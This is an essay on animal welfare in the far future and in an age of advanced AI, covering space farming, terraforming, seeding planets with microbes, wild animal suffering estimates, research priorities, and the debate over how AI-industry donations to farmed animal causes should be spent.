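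Lunar Hatch, a project run by the French ocean research institute Ifremer, aims to raise sea bass on the Moon. Ifremer's *Fish on the menu at the future moon base?* reports that sea bass eggs cope very well with weightlessness. The researchers would send eggs because 200 of them fit in a cube 10 centimetres across, while 200 adult fish would need more than a cubic metre, according to the University of Montpellier's *From the Sea to the Moon*. Shrimps and worms would eat the fish's waste and then be fed to the fish, according to *Aquaculture in space*. SalmonBusiness' *Forget Canada* says the team is preparing to send fertilised eggs into orbit.

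These plans involve few fish. Newsband's *Scientists aim to farm seafood on lunar soil* gives a figure of about 200 fish for seven people on a 16-week mission, or about 650 a year, while farms on Earth kill about 130 billion fish a year. But a large settlement with the same diet would farm about 93 fish per person per year, nearly six times the present average on Earth.

Eckerström Liedholm refers readers to Yip Fai Tse, who argued in 2022 that farming might last and spread into space. Tse starts from the animals killed per person over a lifetime at 2017 rates, which are about 1,600 vertebrates and 12,000 invertebrates, mostly insects. Tse then guesses that there is a 10% chance of settlers in the solar system farming vertebrates at a tenth of that rate, and a 20% chance of them farming invertebrates at half of it. The expected number of animals killed per settler is

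$$\underbrace{0.10 \times 0.10 \times 1{,}600}_{16 \text{ vertebrates}} + \underbrace{0.20 \times 0.50 \times 12{,}000}_{1{,}200 \text{ invertebrates}}$$

Tse has reasons for not putting these chances at zero. Some fish and insects turn feed into food more efficiently than chickens do, and people may also want animals for other purposes, such as growing organs for transplants. Inefficient products can also survive as luxuries. Silk is one of the least efficient fibres to make, yet people still kill roughly 25 billion silkworms a year for it. The percentages are guesses, however. Almost 99% of the expected animals are invertebrates, so the importance of space farming depends heavily on how much an insect or a shrimp can suffer.

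### Recreating ecosystems

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and surface so that organisms from Earth can live there. Hardy microbes would come first, then perhaps plants, and eventually animals. Tomasik (2014) objects that people who propose this almost always ignore what the animals would feel. The animals would be there to support settlers or to establish life on a barren planet, but they would face predation, disease and early death.

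*Wild animal welfare in the far future* (Šimčikas, 2022) describes a scenario in which a single AGI obeys people who want space settled by humans and wildlife rather than machines. Šimčikas thinks most people today would probably prefer this. The AGI might then terraform a large share of the galaxy's roughly 300 million habitable planets. The danger to animals in this scenario comes from successful alignment, so work to stop AI from escaping human control would not prevent it. Published estimates of how long terraforming takes range from 50 years to 100 million years, and AGI could shorten that time.

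Settlers might also live in large structures built in space. Structures made from the material in Ceres, the largest asteroid, could provide over a hundred times Earth's land area. Šimčikas tentatively thinks such structures are more likely than terraformed planets, though they would have less need for wildlife and fewer places, like deep oceans, that humans leave alone. They could still include nature. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, describes a proposal for sealed ecosystems on the Moon, Mars and water-rich asteroids.

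### Seeding planets with microbes

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to a lifeless planet in the hope that they take hold and evolve. It needs much less technology than terraforming. A one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores would be enough, according to a study that Centauri Dreams summarises, and spores could survive millions of years in transit. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects small countries and rich individuals to be able to afford such a probe very soon.

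O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that if animals did evolve on a planet seeded with life from Earth, suffering would probably prevail. Natural selection favours traits that increase reproduction, even if they cause animals pain. A species can thrive by producing thousands of young, nearly all of which starve or get eaten, and this could happen on any planet where life evolves. O'Brien also argues, without adding up pleasure and pain, that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents have to children, and that nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolve on another planet millions of years after the probe left.

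*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* offers another reason to expect suffering. Pain is very effective at making an animal avoid injury, and some evidence suggests that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward. Selection might therefore favour pain directly.

A probe would cause suffering only if several conditions were met, though. It must reach a planet that has no life and would not have acquired any later. The microbes must survive and evolve into sentient animals before a civilisation takes over the planet. On Earth, animals appeared only after about three billion years of life. Engineers might speed up evolution about a thousandfold by modifying the microbes, but that would still take about three million years. AI could easily transform or dismantle the planet before then.

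In *To seed or not to seed*, Sandberg and Soryl (2025) propose a temporary moratorium on seeding planets with life, until people can predict the long-term results well enough to decide soundly. They reach this conclusion from different views. One leans towards biocentrism, the view that life is valuable in itself, which would make seeding a duty, and the other towards welfarism, the view that only the welfare of beings matters, which would make a dead planet better than one full of misery. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, likewise finds that seeding might be extremely good or extremely bad, depending on what one counts.

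Biocentrists would lose some chances to spread life by waiting, but only a negligible share. As the universe expands, about three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, taking roughly a billion potentially habitable planets with them. Billions of galaxies are still reachable, so waiting a century would lose only about 300 of them. Seeding a planet with microbes, however, could not be undone once they had spread.

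### Simulating animals

Tomasik expects most minds in the far future to be digital, and some might be animals. People might build virtual forests to see what Earth used to look like, or fill games with creatures to fight. Biologists might simulate evolution to study it. If the designers gave the animals brains detailed enough to feel, the animals could suffer when predators ate them.

Simulated animals would add to suffering only if they can feel, and their number would depend on computing power rather than land. Šimčikas doubts that detailed simulations of nature would use much of that power, because they would be expensive and designers would look for shortcuts. A deer in a game, for example, has to run away convincingly but doesn't have to feel afraid. Šimčikas also considers it impossible to predict how much computing would go to such simulations, and can convince himself that they are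 either the most or the least important possibility.

### How few ecosystems would outweigh today's suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that for every human alive there are 3 to 4 farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish and about 10,000 wild vertebrates. That is roughly 17 farmed animals to 10,000 wild ones. Suppose a terraformed planet held as many wild vertebrates as Earth, suffering just as much on average, and suppose a farmed animal suffers *k* times as much as a wild one. The number of such planets needed to match all the suffering of farmed and wild vertebrates today is

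$$\frac{10{,}000 + 17k}{10{,}000}$$

| How much more a farmed animal suffers than a wild one | Planets needed to match farming alone | Planets needed to match farmed and wild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 times as much | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 times as much | 17 | 18 |

So two or three planets would be enough unless farmed animals suffer thousands of times as much as wild ones. Newer estimates of the number of farmed fish would roughly double the 17, but that changes little. Including insects would make farming an even smaller part of the total, since wild insects far outnumber farmed ones. A dry planet like Mars would hold far fewer vertebrates than Earth, because most wild vertebrates are fish.

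If people terraformed just 1% of the galaxy's habitable planets, they would create three million ecosystems like Earth's. Even a one-in-a-million chance of this would add three Earths' worth of wild animal suffering in expectation. This estimate depends on the one-in-a-million figure, for which nobody has any evidence. To be consistent, a donor who rejects arguments for AI safety that rest on tiny probabilities should also reject this one.

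### Reasons to expect few animals in space

Raising animals is an inefficient way to feed settlers, because a sealed habitat has to produce all its own feed and oxygen, and people could eat plants or cultivated meat instead. Lunar Hatch partly offsets this by recycling the fish's waste, but the recycling needs energy and equipment too. The inefficiency matters most at a small base, where mass is tightly limited. A rich settlement could afford fish or a nature reserve anyway, just as people on Earth pay for silk.

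Animals are badly suited to long journeys between stars, but machines can go almost anywhere. Signals in a brain travel at up to 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so computers spread around the Sun could use far more energy than life on any planet's surface. For reasons like these, Šimčikas thinks digital minds matter much more in the long run and does not consider wildlife in space a top priority.

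This seems a good reason for someone focused on the far future to put digital minds ahead of animals, if digital minds can be sentient. But it would also make biological humans a tiny part of the future, so anyone who dismisses animals for this reason would have to dismiss biological humans too. And three million planets of wildlife would be just as bad for the animals on them even if happy digital minds filled the rest of the galaxy.

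Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect fewer animals per human than today, even if people terraform other planets, because wild populations have been shrinking. But that trend comes from people taking over land that animals already used, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if settlers deliberately introduced animals to an empty planet.

### If wild lives are good

The planet calculation counts only suffering. If wild animals' lives are good on balance, which is disputed even for Earth, more ecosystems would be an improvement. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, spreading present-day life through space came out good when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number, which gives small brains more weight. For example, if there are 10,000 fish for each person and each fish has 10 million neurons, the fish together count about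 as much as one person when weighted by neurons. Weighted by the square root, they count as much as 108 people, so the fish's lives determine the result.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies that a small surplus of pleasure would not justify creating a biosphere. Parents who expected one of their children to live in agony could not excuse it by saying the others would be happy. A commenter on Centauri Dreams objected that the same reasoning would condemn having children at all. But parents can look after a child, and most children don't die of hunger or disease in their first weeks, whereas most wild animals do.

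Opposing the creation of wild animals does not commit anyone to wanting to wipe out those that exist, contrary to another objection. Similarly, it is wrong to conceive a child while planning to abandon it, but that gives nobody a reason to kill orphans.

### What could be done now

International law requires space missions to avoid contaminating other planets, mainly so that scientists searching for alien life don't find microbes from Earth. Šimčikas suggests extending this law to other solar systems, which could make deliberately seeding planets with life illegal without requiring agreement about wild animal welfare. But enforcement is weak, and private companies seem to have ignored the existing rules without penalty. *Space ports must be locked down* proposes the much stronger step of shutting launch sites, which would give up all the benefits of spaceflight to prevent seeding, though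 nobody is doing it yet.

Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough once many people can afford a probe. If 100 governments, companies and billionaires each had only a 1% chance of sending one, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. But probes need rockets, and in a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might then stop most attempts by refusing launch licences, though a single small rocket from elsewhere could still carry a kilogram of spores.

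Campaigning for a ban could also backfire by giving someone the idea of seeding a planet with life. Šimčikas was unsure whether to publish his article for this reason, and suggests talking to specialists before talking to the public. The specialists may be easier to persuade than people who think about nature on Earth, because the objection that suffering in nature is none of humanity's business wouldn't apply to a planet that humans had seeded.

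The case for delaying seeding is strong, since people would lose almost nothing by waiting and even those who disagree about the value of wild life can support a delay. There is only a weak case for moving much money from hens or AI safety to animals in space, because it depends on guesses about what settlers will want, and nobody has shown that a donation today would change that. A few researchers could do most of the work that is useful now, such as proposing rules for seeding and following settlement plans so that somebody raises animal welfare before the designs are fixed. Šimčikas thinks nearly all research on making new ecosystems kinder can wait until people have better technology and know what they will build.

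## Whether wild animal work should wait for advanced AI

Šimčikas would put off research on ecosystems in space because people will have better technology later. The same reasoning could apply to wild animals on Earth, since nobody yet knows how to help them on a large scale. If AI will soon understand ecology far better than people do, donors could spend their money on hen welfare or AI safety now and leave wild animals for later. That plan would work only if somebody still wanted to help wild animals by then.

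### Whether wild animals' lives are bad on balance

Many fish, frogs and insects produce thousands or millions of young and give them little care. A cod can lay two million eggs, and in a stable population only about two of them become adults. Most hatchlings soon die of hunger, disease or predation. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that suffering outweighs happiness in nature because most animals die before they have had much chance to enjoy anything.

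In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model of evolution that seemed to support the same conclusion. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in it, and the corrected model allows either answer. It assumes that animals enjoy success at reproducing and suffer when they fail, and that both feelings cost the body something to produce. Natural selection then makes the contrast between them as strong as the animal can afford. In a simple version with *n* failures for every success, selection maximises

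$$\ln(1+C_E)+\ln(1+C_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{C_E+nC_S}{n+1}=M$$

Here *C<sub>E</sub>* and *C<sub>S</sub>* are the costs of enjoyment and suffering, the logarithms are the amounts of feeling those costs produce, and *M* is the average budget per animal. The table shows the result when nine animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Budget (*M*) | Enjoyment of the one that succeeds | Suffering of each that fails | Suffering of all nine |
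|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 7.2 |

When failure is common, suffering uses up more of an animal's resources, so selection makes each failure hurt less. This more than makes up for the number of failures when animals have few resources for feelings, but not when they have many. Suffering may therefore be more likely to outweigh enjoyment in animals with intense feelings.

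Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, thinks such models tell us little. Gloor also rejects the related argument that, because an animal learns nothing from pain it can't avoid, evolution should dull that pain. Gloor would rather study the lives of representative animals.

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that wild animals' lives may be better than they look. A chase by a predator usually lasts only a minute or two, and fear may dull the pain of being caught. In one experiment, rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect. Wild animals also eat, rest, play and explore, which probably all feel good.

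Browning and Veit also rework an example of Horta's, in which a tenth of a cod's two million eggs hatch, each hatchling counts for a tenth of an adult, and each suffers intensely for ten seconds before it dies. They suppose that the two survivors live 16 years each and that their lives are just barely good, at 0.1 on a scale where the worst suffering scores −100. In days at full intensity, that gives

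$$\underbrace{2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 10 \text{ seconds}}_{\text{suffering: about 2.3 days}} \quad \text{against} \quad \underbrace{2 \times 5{,}840 \text{ days} \times 0.001}_{\text{pleasure: about 11.7 days}}$$

Pleasure outweighs suffering by about five to one (Browning and Veit say more than eight to one). But if each hatchling suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds, suffering would outweigh pleasure. The example shows that huge numbers of early deaths don't settle whether there is more suffering than pleasure in the wild, but it can't show which is greater. Browning and Veit accept this and want scientists to measure wild animals' welfare. Many people who work on the subject lean slightly towards pessimism. Šimčikas has put the chance that wild animals have bad lives at 65%, and Eckerström Liedholm thinks it somewhat more likely than not.

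### The case for waiting

Even simple ways of helping wild animals can have unclear results. Bird-safe glass prevents some of the window collisions that may kill over a billion birds a year in North America. But a bird that avoids a window probably gains only a year or two of life before it dies some other way, most often from predation, which might hurt more. If bird numbers rose, the birds would also eat more insects. Similarly, if a vaccine lets more animals survive, whether that is good depends partly on whether their lives are good, which nobody knows.

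*Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* (Šimčikas, 2023) describes a 2021 search for wild animal welfare projects that could start within a few years. Šimčikas found none that looked as cost-effective as the best farm animal work, and most of the researchers he asked thought it unlikely that anyone would find one soon. He put the chance of someone finding one within ten years at about 20%, though he added in 2024 that his views had changed quite a lot. Rowe (2026), in *Three necessary pillars for wild animal welfare at scale*, still thinks nobody can help wild animals at scale and be confident of doing good, mainly because the science is missing.

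In *Transformative AI and wild animals* (2025), Graham, writing as strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, considers the possibility that AI could solve within a few years problems that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years of research. For example, satellites might track the health of small animals, and audio recorders might pick up their heart rates. AI could then use this data to predict how a change in one species would affect the others. If so, researchers who spend the next decade building models by hand to make such predictions may be wasting their time.

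In a reply to Šimčikas, Tomasik suggests a way to avoid some of the complexity. If most small animals have bad lives, anything that reduces plant growth helps by reducing their numbers, and nobody has to model the whole food web. For instance, governments could cut irrigation subsidies. But this works only if most of these animals do have bad lives. Šimčikas worried that he might change his mind in ten years, and expected almost everyone to oppose reducing wild populations on purpose. Browning and Veit add that removing a cause of suffering is better than removing the animals, because the animals can then enjoy their lives.

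AI policy and farm reforms also affect wild animals, though, so complexity isn't a special objection to wild animal work. A donor who ignores those effects when funding other causes can't consistently demand a full account of them before funding a replacement for rat poison. The case for waiting is much stronger for plans to redesign whole ecosystems, which would affect far more animals and be harder to reverse.

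### What waiting could cost

Even if an advanced AI knew how to help wild animals, people might never tell it to. Graham thinks an AI aligned with the median American would probably not care about wild animal welfare at all. People support some narrow kinds of help for wild animals, but Eckerström Liedholm warns that this support might not extend to large interventions made purely for the animals' sake. Conservationists care about species and habitats, and many animal rights advocates think people should leave wild animals alone. These groups can mostly support the same research now because there are few interventions to disagree about. If AI made hundreds of interventions possible within a few years, the groups would have to face all those disagreements at once.

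Technophobia could also get in the way. Graham believes gene editing could already improve many wild animals' lives, but finds it hard to say so in public without sounding naive. Some scientists now dismiss AI in the same way, and might refuse to use it even if it offered good ways to help animals.

Value lock-in would make these problems permanent. A rule protecting wild animals' freedom might sound kind but prevent people from treating their diseases. Vaintrob and West worry about agreements to protect "historical practices", which could also preserve wildlife in something like its present form.

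Waiting could also leave the AI short of data. Graham expects AI to get better at theory and modelling before robots can do much fieldwork. An AI might propose a blood test for stress in wild mice, but people would still have to catch the mice and check that the test tracks how they feel. Stress hormones alone are a poor guide, because they can rise with pleasure as well as pain. Luke Hecht, the science director of Wild Animal Initiative, told Graham that officials might accept an AI's best guess and stop paying for the research needed to check it.

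### What people can already do

The best precedent is the campaign against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat into living animals from open wounds. Between the 1960s and the early 2000s, governments eliminated it from the United States and Central America by releasing sterile flies, whose wild mates then had no offspring. According to Screwworm Free Future, a group that wants to eliminate the remaining populations, the fly still infests hundreds of millions of animals a year in South America.

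*Policy advocacy for eradicating screwworm looks remarkably cost-effective*, a 2024 proposal, recommends eradicating screwworm with a gene drive, an engineered gene that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so spreads through a wild population. Screwworm Free Future's *Launching Screwworm-Free Future* estimates that each dollar donated could spare about 100 animals an excruciating death, but calls the uncertainty extreme. One weakness is that little is known about how often the screwworm fly infests most wild species. The fly also causes $3.5 to $7 billion of livestock losses a year in South America, so governments have a reason to act even if they don't care about wild animals.

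The earlier screwworm campaign showed that people can remove a terrible cause of suffering across a huge area, but not that wild animals became better off overall, because the survivors live longer, die of something else and may become more numerous. Keeping the flies out also takes continued work, since they have breached the barrier in Panama that kept them from returning north.

Rodent contraception is a less drastic change. Poisons that stop blood from clotting cause rats and mice intense and prolonged suffering. If contraceptives kept rodent numbers at the level that poison does now, other species should be little affected. The drugs work in laboratories, but pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that they work in the field, according to Wild Animal Initiative. It wants to run a research competition with a prize for the best solution. Planning would cost up to $240,000, and the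 competition itself would cost $1 to $3 million. Grilo worries that the effects on other animals could still be larger than those on the rodents.

Vaccination is probably further off as a way to improve welfare. One participant in the discussion of *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* proposes starting with the most severe diseases. The population would grow until something else limited it, but that would probably cause less suffering than an unusually terrible disease. This is a sensible rule for choosing targets, though it would need checking for each species. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*, a 2026 article, also takes a precautionary approach to intervention, to try to reconcile a duty to help with the risk of doing harm.

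A former Wild Animal Initiative staff member, commenting on the organisation's 2026 strategy, gave rough dates for several of these projects. The table adds the chance that each project would still matter when it was ready. These chances come from the alternative curve in Vaintrob and West's review, in which ordinary animal work has a median of nine years before AI makes it irrelevant. The last row uses Graham's estimate for the field as a whole.

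| Project | Years until ready | Chance that it still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether bird-safe glass does more good than harm | 3 to 5 | 68% to 79% |
| Rodent contraception at scale | 5 to 8 | 54% to 68% |
| A vaccination project worth recommending | Up to 10 | At least 46% |
| A robust academic field that influences policy | About 20 | 21% |

Even on this pessimistic curve, rodent contraception is more likely than not to be useful. But the dates hold only if the research succeeds, and the former staff member acknowledges that vaccination might not work.

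### Building the field and leaving some questions to AI

Most wild animal advocates favour building the field now and delaying large interventions until researchers understand their effects. Wild Animal Initiative has funded 84 research teams, and its new grants follow a sequence in which researchers first study a species' basic problems, then test ways of measuring its welfare, then find out what affects that welfare, and only then try an intervention. *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science* (Elliott and Graham, 2026) introduced the subject to other scientists in a mainstream ecology journal, which suggests that the field is gaining legitimacy.

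Progress is slow, however. A funded project may need months to find a student or get permits, then has to wait for the right season and for a journal to publish the results. Most projects Wild Animal Initiative has funded haven't published yet. A critic of the 2026 strategy complained that after seven years and millions of dollars the organisation couldn't point to a single animal it had helped. The former staff member replied that without this research nobody can know whether other animal work does more good than harm, since changes in farming affect wild animals too. That is a good reason to fund some research, but it doesn't show that the present programme will produce answers in time to use them.

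To save time, Graham sorts research questions by whether AI will soon be able to answer them. Modelling can probably wait. Graham would prioritise it if advanced AI weren't in prospect, but now favours physiological experiments and field data, which AI can't easily produce. Some modelling and theory is still needed now because other work depends on it. For example, researchers can't compare the lives of two species until they have at least one trustworthy measure of welfare.

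The right mix depends on when AI overtakes the most highly trained people at intellectual work. Graham uses 20 years as the dividing line, since the field needs about that long to mature:

- If AI takes longer than that, build the academic field much as before.
- If it arrives sooner but its effects are hard to predict, divide the effort between helping animals soon, building the field and preparing to use AI.
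- If it arrives sooner and will almost certainly make academic science irrelevant, stop building the field and do only the other two.

Graham prefers the second option. Field-building would remain useful if officials still listened to scientists, and 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each would probably achieve more than 50 scientists with ten each. In April 2025, Graham put the chance that AI would speed up the science enough to make academic field-building a mistake at only 5%, and cited experts who gave advanced AI a 10% to 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. A year later, Eckerström Liedholm collected forecasts with median arrival dates of 2030, 2032 and 2047, so the first option now seems to depend on most forecasters being wrong. Shorter timelines also strengthen the case for public communication, because people may have to decide what to do for wild animals much sooner than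 the movement had planned.

Vaintrob and West recommend that most animal work aimed at the world after the AI transition focus on wild animals, because they expect few farmed animals to remain. But under their rule of ignoring benefits more than ten years away, a field that takes 20 years to mature would not count on its own. The case for an exception is stronger for good welfare data and a wider willingness to help wild animals, since both could still influence how people use AI.

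Keeping these options open costs little. Wild Animal Initiative's target budget for 2026 is $4.1 million, about 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. Despite his doubts, Šimčikas wouldn't cut wild animal funding to zero, but he didn't think spending $8 million a year instead of $2 million would make the movement much more likely to succeed. If robots can catch and test wild animals sooner than Graham expects, even the fieldwork could wait, and the most urgent job would be persuading people to use the robots.

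## How animal advocates have answered AI's rise in priority

In planning for wild animals, Graham accepts that AI is coming and works around it. Other advocates think the movement is giving AI too much attention, or the wrong kind. In 2026, people who had grown rich from AI began giving large sums to help farmed animals, so advocates now argue about how to spend that money as well as whether AI takes money away from them.

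### Objections to the turn towards AI

The philosopher Alice Crary has argued that longtermism's speculation about the future draws help away from victims anyone can see. Her argument belongs to a wider critique in *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a book of essays she edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen. Several contributors argue that effective altruists fund work whose results they can measure, which favours corporate campaigns over sanctuaries, vegan community groups and other work meant to change how people see animals.

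One objection is that hen campaigns are too measurable, and the other is that AI work isn't measurable enough. Both can be right, though they seem to conflict, if the underlying problem is that a few funders who reason the same way decide what counts as good work. The best reply is that somebody has to choose between a sanctuary for 200 hens and a campaign that covers millions, even if they refuse to count. Still, counting can make campaigns look better than they are, because pledges are easy to count.

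There is little evidence that AI's rise in priority has reduced funding for animal welfare. There is more reason to worry that it will draw people away from careers in animal welfare, since 80,000 Hours no longer researches jobs outside AI.

Another charge is that people who worry about AI overlook animals. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a survey of the organisations involved, concludes that the leading companies, regulators and standards bodies, which have the most power over AI, show little alignment with animal welfare goals. But some people focused on AI have considered animals and ranked them second, a judgment that advocates can dispute. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that the worst futures are ones in which someone deliberately tortures huge numbers of humans, because that would be worse than the incidental suffering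 of animals in a world full of rainforests.

Peter Singer, whose work helped to start the modern animal movement, has argued, together with Moret and others, that AI developers should take animals into account. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes him calling the new AI fortunes a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. One quotation in a news story is weak evidence of how he would divide money between poverty, animals and AI safety.

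### A request for one concrete example

Siobhan Ball, who had spent several years working for animal advocacy organisations, raised the most practical objection in April 2026. *AI and animal welfare* (Ball, 2026) argues that AI companies build systems to do what people want, and that most people want cheap meat. In Ball's view, persuading a company to add concern for animals would therefore produce only superficial concern, which would give way as soon as it conflicted with profit. Ball asks for a plain statement of what an AI company is planning, how advocates could change it, and how many animals would suffer less as a result. Without one, Ball fears, people will go along with the trend without understanding it. Ball would rather use AI to make cultivated meat cheaper.

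Constance Li, who runs Sentient Futures, replied that staff at AI companies care more about animals than the average person. She said many are open to changes that don't make a model less capable, make people less safe or substantially reduce profit. The profit condition is a large concession, because farms keep hens in cages to save money.

Li's best example was the European Union's code of practice for AI, which lists risks to non-human welfare. A small team, mostly volunteers, got these risks included by taking part in the consultations, and met almost no opposition because the animal industries weren't watching. Advocates don't yet have the capacity to make sure anyone enforces the code. When Ball asked for other examples, Li had "nothing as concrete", but mentioned an effort to include animals in safety rules for self-driving vehicles.

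Li also said that Sentient Futures doesn't work on cultivated meat directly because the group lacks the industry expertise and even experienced food scientists are losing their jobs. Another respondent, who had worked on machine learning for alternative proteins, doubted that AI could yet simulate the experiments Ball had in mind, and thought that designing laboratory experiments better and automating them would bring gains sooner.

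Ball's request was fair, and the replies only partly met it. The European clause shows that advocates can change a rule, but nobody can yet say how many animals it will help. Ball still wondered how work that is mostly preparation could be so urgent. It can be urgent if it will have trained people ready before the important decisions are made, but that is hard to promise when nobody knows when those decisions will come.

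### What advocates are doing differently

Many advocates can continue much of their current work while still taking AI into account. Vaintrob and West concluded that radical changes to animal work were not yet warranted because most of the promising ideas still needed research. Harris lists bigger changes that advocates could reasonably make: concentrating on immediate results, shaping how AI affects animals, getting AI systems or the people who control them to give more weight to animals, building the movement's capacity, or switching to protecting AI systems that might be sentient. They could also move into AI safety work that includes all sentient beings.

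Sentient Futures runs courses, conferences and a project incubator for people interested in AI and animals. It accepted about 100 of 300 applicants for its autumn course and about 200 of 300 for its expanded spring course. In the incubator, about 40 groups of mentors and mentees spent eight weeks on projects. Li says the group is trying to help people who are already convinced, not to persuade the public or even other advocates. Only 4% of the messages in its online community are in public channels, which may be one reason outsiders find its work vague.

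Other advocates address the public. Plant Based News' *AI And Animals* describes a documentary by the charity Animal Ethics, which warns that there is a "limited window of time" to decide whether AI helps farmed animals or makes their lives worse.

The Falcon Fund, launched in April 2026, is meant to turn the field's ideas into projects. One of its donors wants better tests of how models treat animals and an organisation to monitor how farms, researchers and ecological managers use AI. *The state of the AIxAnimals field* admits that the field is "very much behind" and confused people by building a community before it had concrete projects. Grantmakers have pooled $300,000 for training, field-building and research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a $2 to $4 million round for animal welfare, though it may not pay out until 2027.

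Advocates can also use AI as a tool without making it their cause. Bollard is especially keen on new projects that use AI to speed up corporate and legislative campaigns, improve alternative proteins or develop more humane farm technology.

### Money from the AI industry

Donors connected to the AI industry had given roughly $40 million to farmed animal work in 2026 by late July, according to Bollard's figure in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026). That is more than two-fifths of what Coefficient Giving gave to farm animals in all of 2025, and about ten times the most that the two new funding pots for AI and animals would hold.

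Much of the momentum came from Bollard's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast in August 2025. Patel offered to match $250,000 of donations through FarmKind, a platform for giving to farmed animal charities, and donors claimed all of it in under two days. Patel and Bollard then began organising dinners about factory farming at AI companies. Patel's campaign raised $2.3 million, and repeat donors have since added $200,000, so most of the $40 million must have come by other routes.

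Much more money could come from Anthropic's founders and employees. The company's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, Bollard reports, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. *Not inevitable, not impossible*, an earlier piece by Bollard, puts the whole farmed animal movement's spending at under $300 million a year. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to farmed animals, it would pay for nearly four years of spending at that level.

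The claim that AI deprives animal causes of money now looks wrong, at least for farmed animals. AI safety is also getting far more money than before, so animals' share of effective altruist giving could shrink even as the amount grows, but more money will still get more hens out of cages. It is more plausible that AI deprives animal causes of people, because higher pay and the urgency of AI may draw talented advocates away.

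Relying on AI money has its own risks. A fall in AI share prices could cut off the donations just after charities had hired staff, and groups that depend on AI employees may find it harder to criticise AI companies. Bollard therefore urges donors outside the industry to make longer commitments and not to keep all their wealth in AI stocks.

### How Bollard would spend it

In *The AI Windfall*, Bollard (2026) argues that animal advocates have long had to limit themselves to the biggest campaigns they could win, but could now take on more and bigger ones. The table gives his main goals and his estimates of how many animals they would help.

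| Goal | Animals it would help |
|---|---|
| End cages and crates in Europe and the Americas, and start to end them elsewhere | About 10 billion alive at any time |
| Stun farmed fish and shrimp before slaughter, then start on wild-caught fish | Over 100 billion a year, eventually trillions |
| Stop using fast-growing chicken breeds, first in Europe and then worldwide | About 70 billion a year |
| End the killing of day-old chicks | 7 billion a year |
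| End routine mutilations, such as castration without pain relief | Billions a year |

He also wants to revive alternative proteins and make factory farming a major political issue. These aims matter to critics who accuse reformers of not trying to shrink the industry. Several of his goals would take many years, which fits his view that Vaintrob and West discount the future too heavily.

Some of the money would go to problems that almost nobody works on. Farms raise 170 to 700 billion fish a year just to feed Mandarin fish, and 160 million to 2.1 billion mice and other animals to feed snakes. Bollard would like one person to take charge of each of these problems and try every way of solving it. He also wants more money to go to Asia, where about 80% of farmed vertebrates live, and thinks most salaries in the movement are too low. When he left law school, he could have earned $160,000 a year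 at a law firm or $42,000 at an animal welfare group.

He expects talent, strategy and discipline to replace money as the main constraints. The cost-effectiveness estimates support the warning about discipline, because they suggest that the next dollar already does much less good than the average one. A sudden increase in funding could reduce its value further unless charities find good new projects. The EA Animal Welfare Fund now plans to distribute at least $20 million a year, about three times what it expected to give in 2025.

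### The dispute over reform

Some advocates think this plan would spend a historic sum on the wrong thing. In September 2026 an open letter from Beyond Cage Free (2026), a campaign led by Anita Krajnc of the Plant Based Treaty, called on effective altruists to move the AI money from welfare reforms to plant-based campaigns. Signatories include PETA, the British group Viva! and Carol J. Adams, co-editor of the 2023 critique. They want funders to judge success mainly by the number of animals in the food system. Cage-free campaigns do badly on this measure because cage-free farms need more hens to produce the same number of eggs. These farms also use more land and emit more greenhouse gas, while plant-based diets would help the climate and public health as well as animals.

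The letter draws on PETA's *The failure of cage-free housing systems* (2026), which argues that moving hens out of cages does not reduce their suffering overall. In *A Fork in the Road*, an interview with Krajnc, Laddi (2026) says there is evidence that cage-free campaigns help no one. By contrast, Cant's *How Corporate Campaigns Advanced Farmed Animal Welfare* (2026) summarises a history of how corporate campaigns became one of the movement's most powerful tools.

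The extra hens count against cage-free farming, but probably not enough to outweigh its benefits. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, leaving the cage halves a hen's suffering, from 0.5 to 0.25 of the worst she can feel, so total suffering would rise only if cage-free farming needed more than twice as many hens. On Grilo's scale, it would take more than five times as many. PETA's conclusion therefore holds only if cage-free barns are nearly as bad as cages, and Animal Charity Evaluators thinks it highly likely that they are considerably better.

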